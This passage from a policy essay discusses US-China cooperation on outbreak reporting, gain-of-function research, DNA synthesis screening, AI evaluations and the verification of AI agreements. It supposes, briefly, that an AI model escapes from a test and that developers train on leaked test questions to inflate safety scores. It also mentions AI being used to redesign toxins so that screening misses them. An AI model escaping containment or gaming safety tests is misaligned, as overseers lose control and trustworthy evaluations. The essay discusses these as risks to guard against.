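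Rivalry has probably made China more secretive about outbreaks, because American politicians have demanded that it pay for the pandemic. But Chinese officials also hid the SARS outbreak for months in 2002 and 2003, when relations were much better. Any government that fears embarrassment or lost trade has a reason to keep an outbreak quiet. To reduce that fear, other countries could promise not to punish a country that reports early. They could, for example, agree to limit travel bans and help pay for the response.

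### Research on dangerous pathogens

In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries that lack adequate oversight. In such research, scientists make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread more easily or resist a vaccine. They may learn which natural strains to watch, but an accident could start a pandemic.

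The case for the funding limit is strong because an agency shouldn't fund an experiment it can't inspect when a mistake could kill people all over the world. The National Institutes of Health indirectly funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology but never received the laboratory notebooks it repeatedly requested. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

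The order doesn't stop Chinese scientists from doing the same research with Chinese money. The United States would gain more safety from an agreement with China on which experiments both countries would ban and how laboratories should report accidents. Such an agreement wouldn't require American funding, so it is compatible with the order. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University have already made a start by helping to write guidelines for biologists' codes of conduct, which were published in 2021.

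### Which joint work would help a rival

In a 2025 paper on technical AI safety, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues considered how cooperation could go wrong. A joint project might speed up dangerous capabilities, help one country more than the other, reveal secrets or give someone a chance to cause harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols were relatively promising areas for cooperation. The same concerns can be used to rank joint work on AI and biology roughly from safest to riskiest.

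| Joint work | What both countries gain | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | When and how a system failed |
| DNA synthesis screening | Terrorists find it harder to order a dangerous virus | Little, unless it gets the sequences that evade screening |
| Verification research | A way to check future agreements | Some details of chips and data centres |
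| Evaluation methods | Better tests for dangerous abilities | Test questions and ways to draw out hidden abilities |

Rivals can start with alerts because a useful message can be short. A government could say that an American model had escaped from a test, list the affected network addresses and explain how to block it, without describing how the model works. The alert might still reveal a weakness in the government's own security, so officials would want to fix that before sharing more.

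Companies that synthesize DNA to order can screen each order by comparing it with the genomes of known pathogens. If a company in Boston refuses a suspicious order, the customer may try one in Shenzhen, so screening in both countries makes each of them safer.

Screening software needs updating as AI improves. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues used AI to redesign toxins so that some screening programs missed them. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers restricted access to the riskiest data, and the two governments could likewise share updates without sharing the dangerous sequences. In the United States, Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise the screening rules, but they missed the deadline.

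Sharing evaluation methods is more sensitive, because someone who knows how to measure a model's hacking skill is close to knowing how to improve it. If American testers gave Chinese colleagues their full method for getting a model to exploit browser flaws, the Chinese military could use it too. Developers could also train on leaked test questions and get high safety scores without making their models any safer.

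The two countries could still compare how many attempts testers should allow, how they estimate uncertainty and what result should delay a release. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments define urgent safety concerns together and share AI research. Sharing ways to make models refuse dangerous requests would help Americans directly, since many American companies use Chinese models.

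Leading researchers from China and the West have discussed some of this unofficially since 2023, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval and should not help people build weapons of mass destruction. These scientists can't commit their governments, but they can find out which ideas the other side would reject before officials risk proposing them.

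### How an agreement on AI could be verified

A government that promised to limit AI training would need a way to prove it had kept its word. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that verifying such a promise is harder than counting missiles, because inspectors can't easily tell what an algorithm can do. It also notes that dual use is harder to police in AI than in nuclear technology, where a power station is fairly easy to distinguish from a bomb.

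Chips are easier to count than algorithms. Ten thousand H100s with their servers and cooling would use roughly 14 megawatts, so a government would struggle to hide such a cluster completely. Inspectors would still need to find out whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

One proposal is for the operator to keep a tamper-proof record of the chips' work. Inspectors would pick random pieces and rerun them on equipment that both sides trust. If a share h of the recorded work is false and they check n pieces, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

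1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the record is false, 60 checks would give a 95 percent chance of catching the operator. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about.

American export controls are meant to slow China's AI, but they also make it even harder to inspect. A Chinese company with smuggled H100s has a strong reason to hide them from any inspector, even if it does not intend to break a safety agreement. Washington could reduce this conflict by promising not to use what companies declare to inspectors for export enforcement, but few in Congress would likely accept an amnesty for smugglers.

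Rivals can research how to verify an agreement long before one takes effect. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion on its territory. The measurements helped settle a dispute over whether a limit on the size of tests could be checked, and a treaty setting that limit took effect in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test ways to monitor a small cluster of old chips, without giving each other access to their best systems.

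### Whether the United States should talk to China at all

Some American sceptics argue that talks give China respectability and information while it keeps building dangerous technology. Sharing detailed evaluation methods does risk giving away useful information, but sharing incident alerts carries little risk. The argument about respectability is weaker, because foreign governments already treat China as a major AI power whether or not American officials meet their Chinese counterparts. A more serious danger is that vague pledges make politicians complacent. Someone who heard that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI could easily think the problem was solved.

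In May, Bessent said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the US led in AI. China may well be more interested in talks with a country whose models could attack its networks. But fear of the latest American models can't be its only motive, because China proposed its own principles for governing AI in October 2023 and attended talks in Geneva in May 2024.

There is even less evidence that the chip controls have won concessions. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls were not on the September agenda. Washington can't offer to relax the controls in exchange for concessions while it refuses to discuss them. If it did make such an offer, it would have to decide what gains in safety would justify letting Chinese developers have more chips. It could at least find out whether Beijing was willing to bargain by making a small, reversible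 offer, such as licences for a fixed number of older chips in return for inspections.

Chinese officials have often said that the United States can't contain China and expect its cooperation at the same time. In 2021 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, compared cooperation on climate change to an oasis that would eventually turn to desert if the wider relationship remained bad. Beijing acted on this view in 2022, when it suspended climate talks and several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to the island.

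Beijing doesn't apply the principle consistently, though. It agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons and AI four months after suspending the arms-control talks, and it went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip rule. Chinese leaders evidently can separate safety from the wider dispute when they want to. But they might cut off contact during a crisis over Taiwan, when an AI accident would be easiest to mistake for an attack. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI dialogue, because officials have put it under the trade talks. The two governments could protect the incident channel by giving it its own technical staff and agreeing in advance to keep it open whatever else they suspend.
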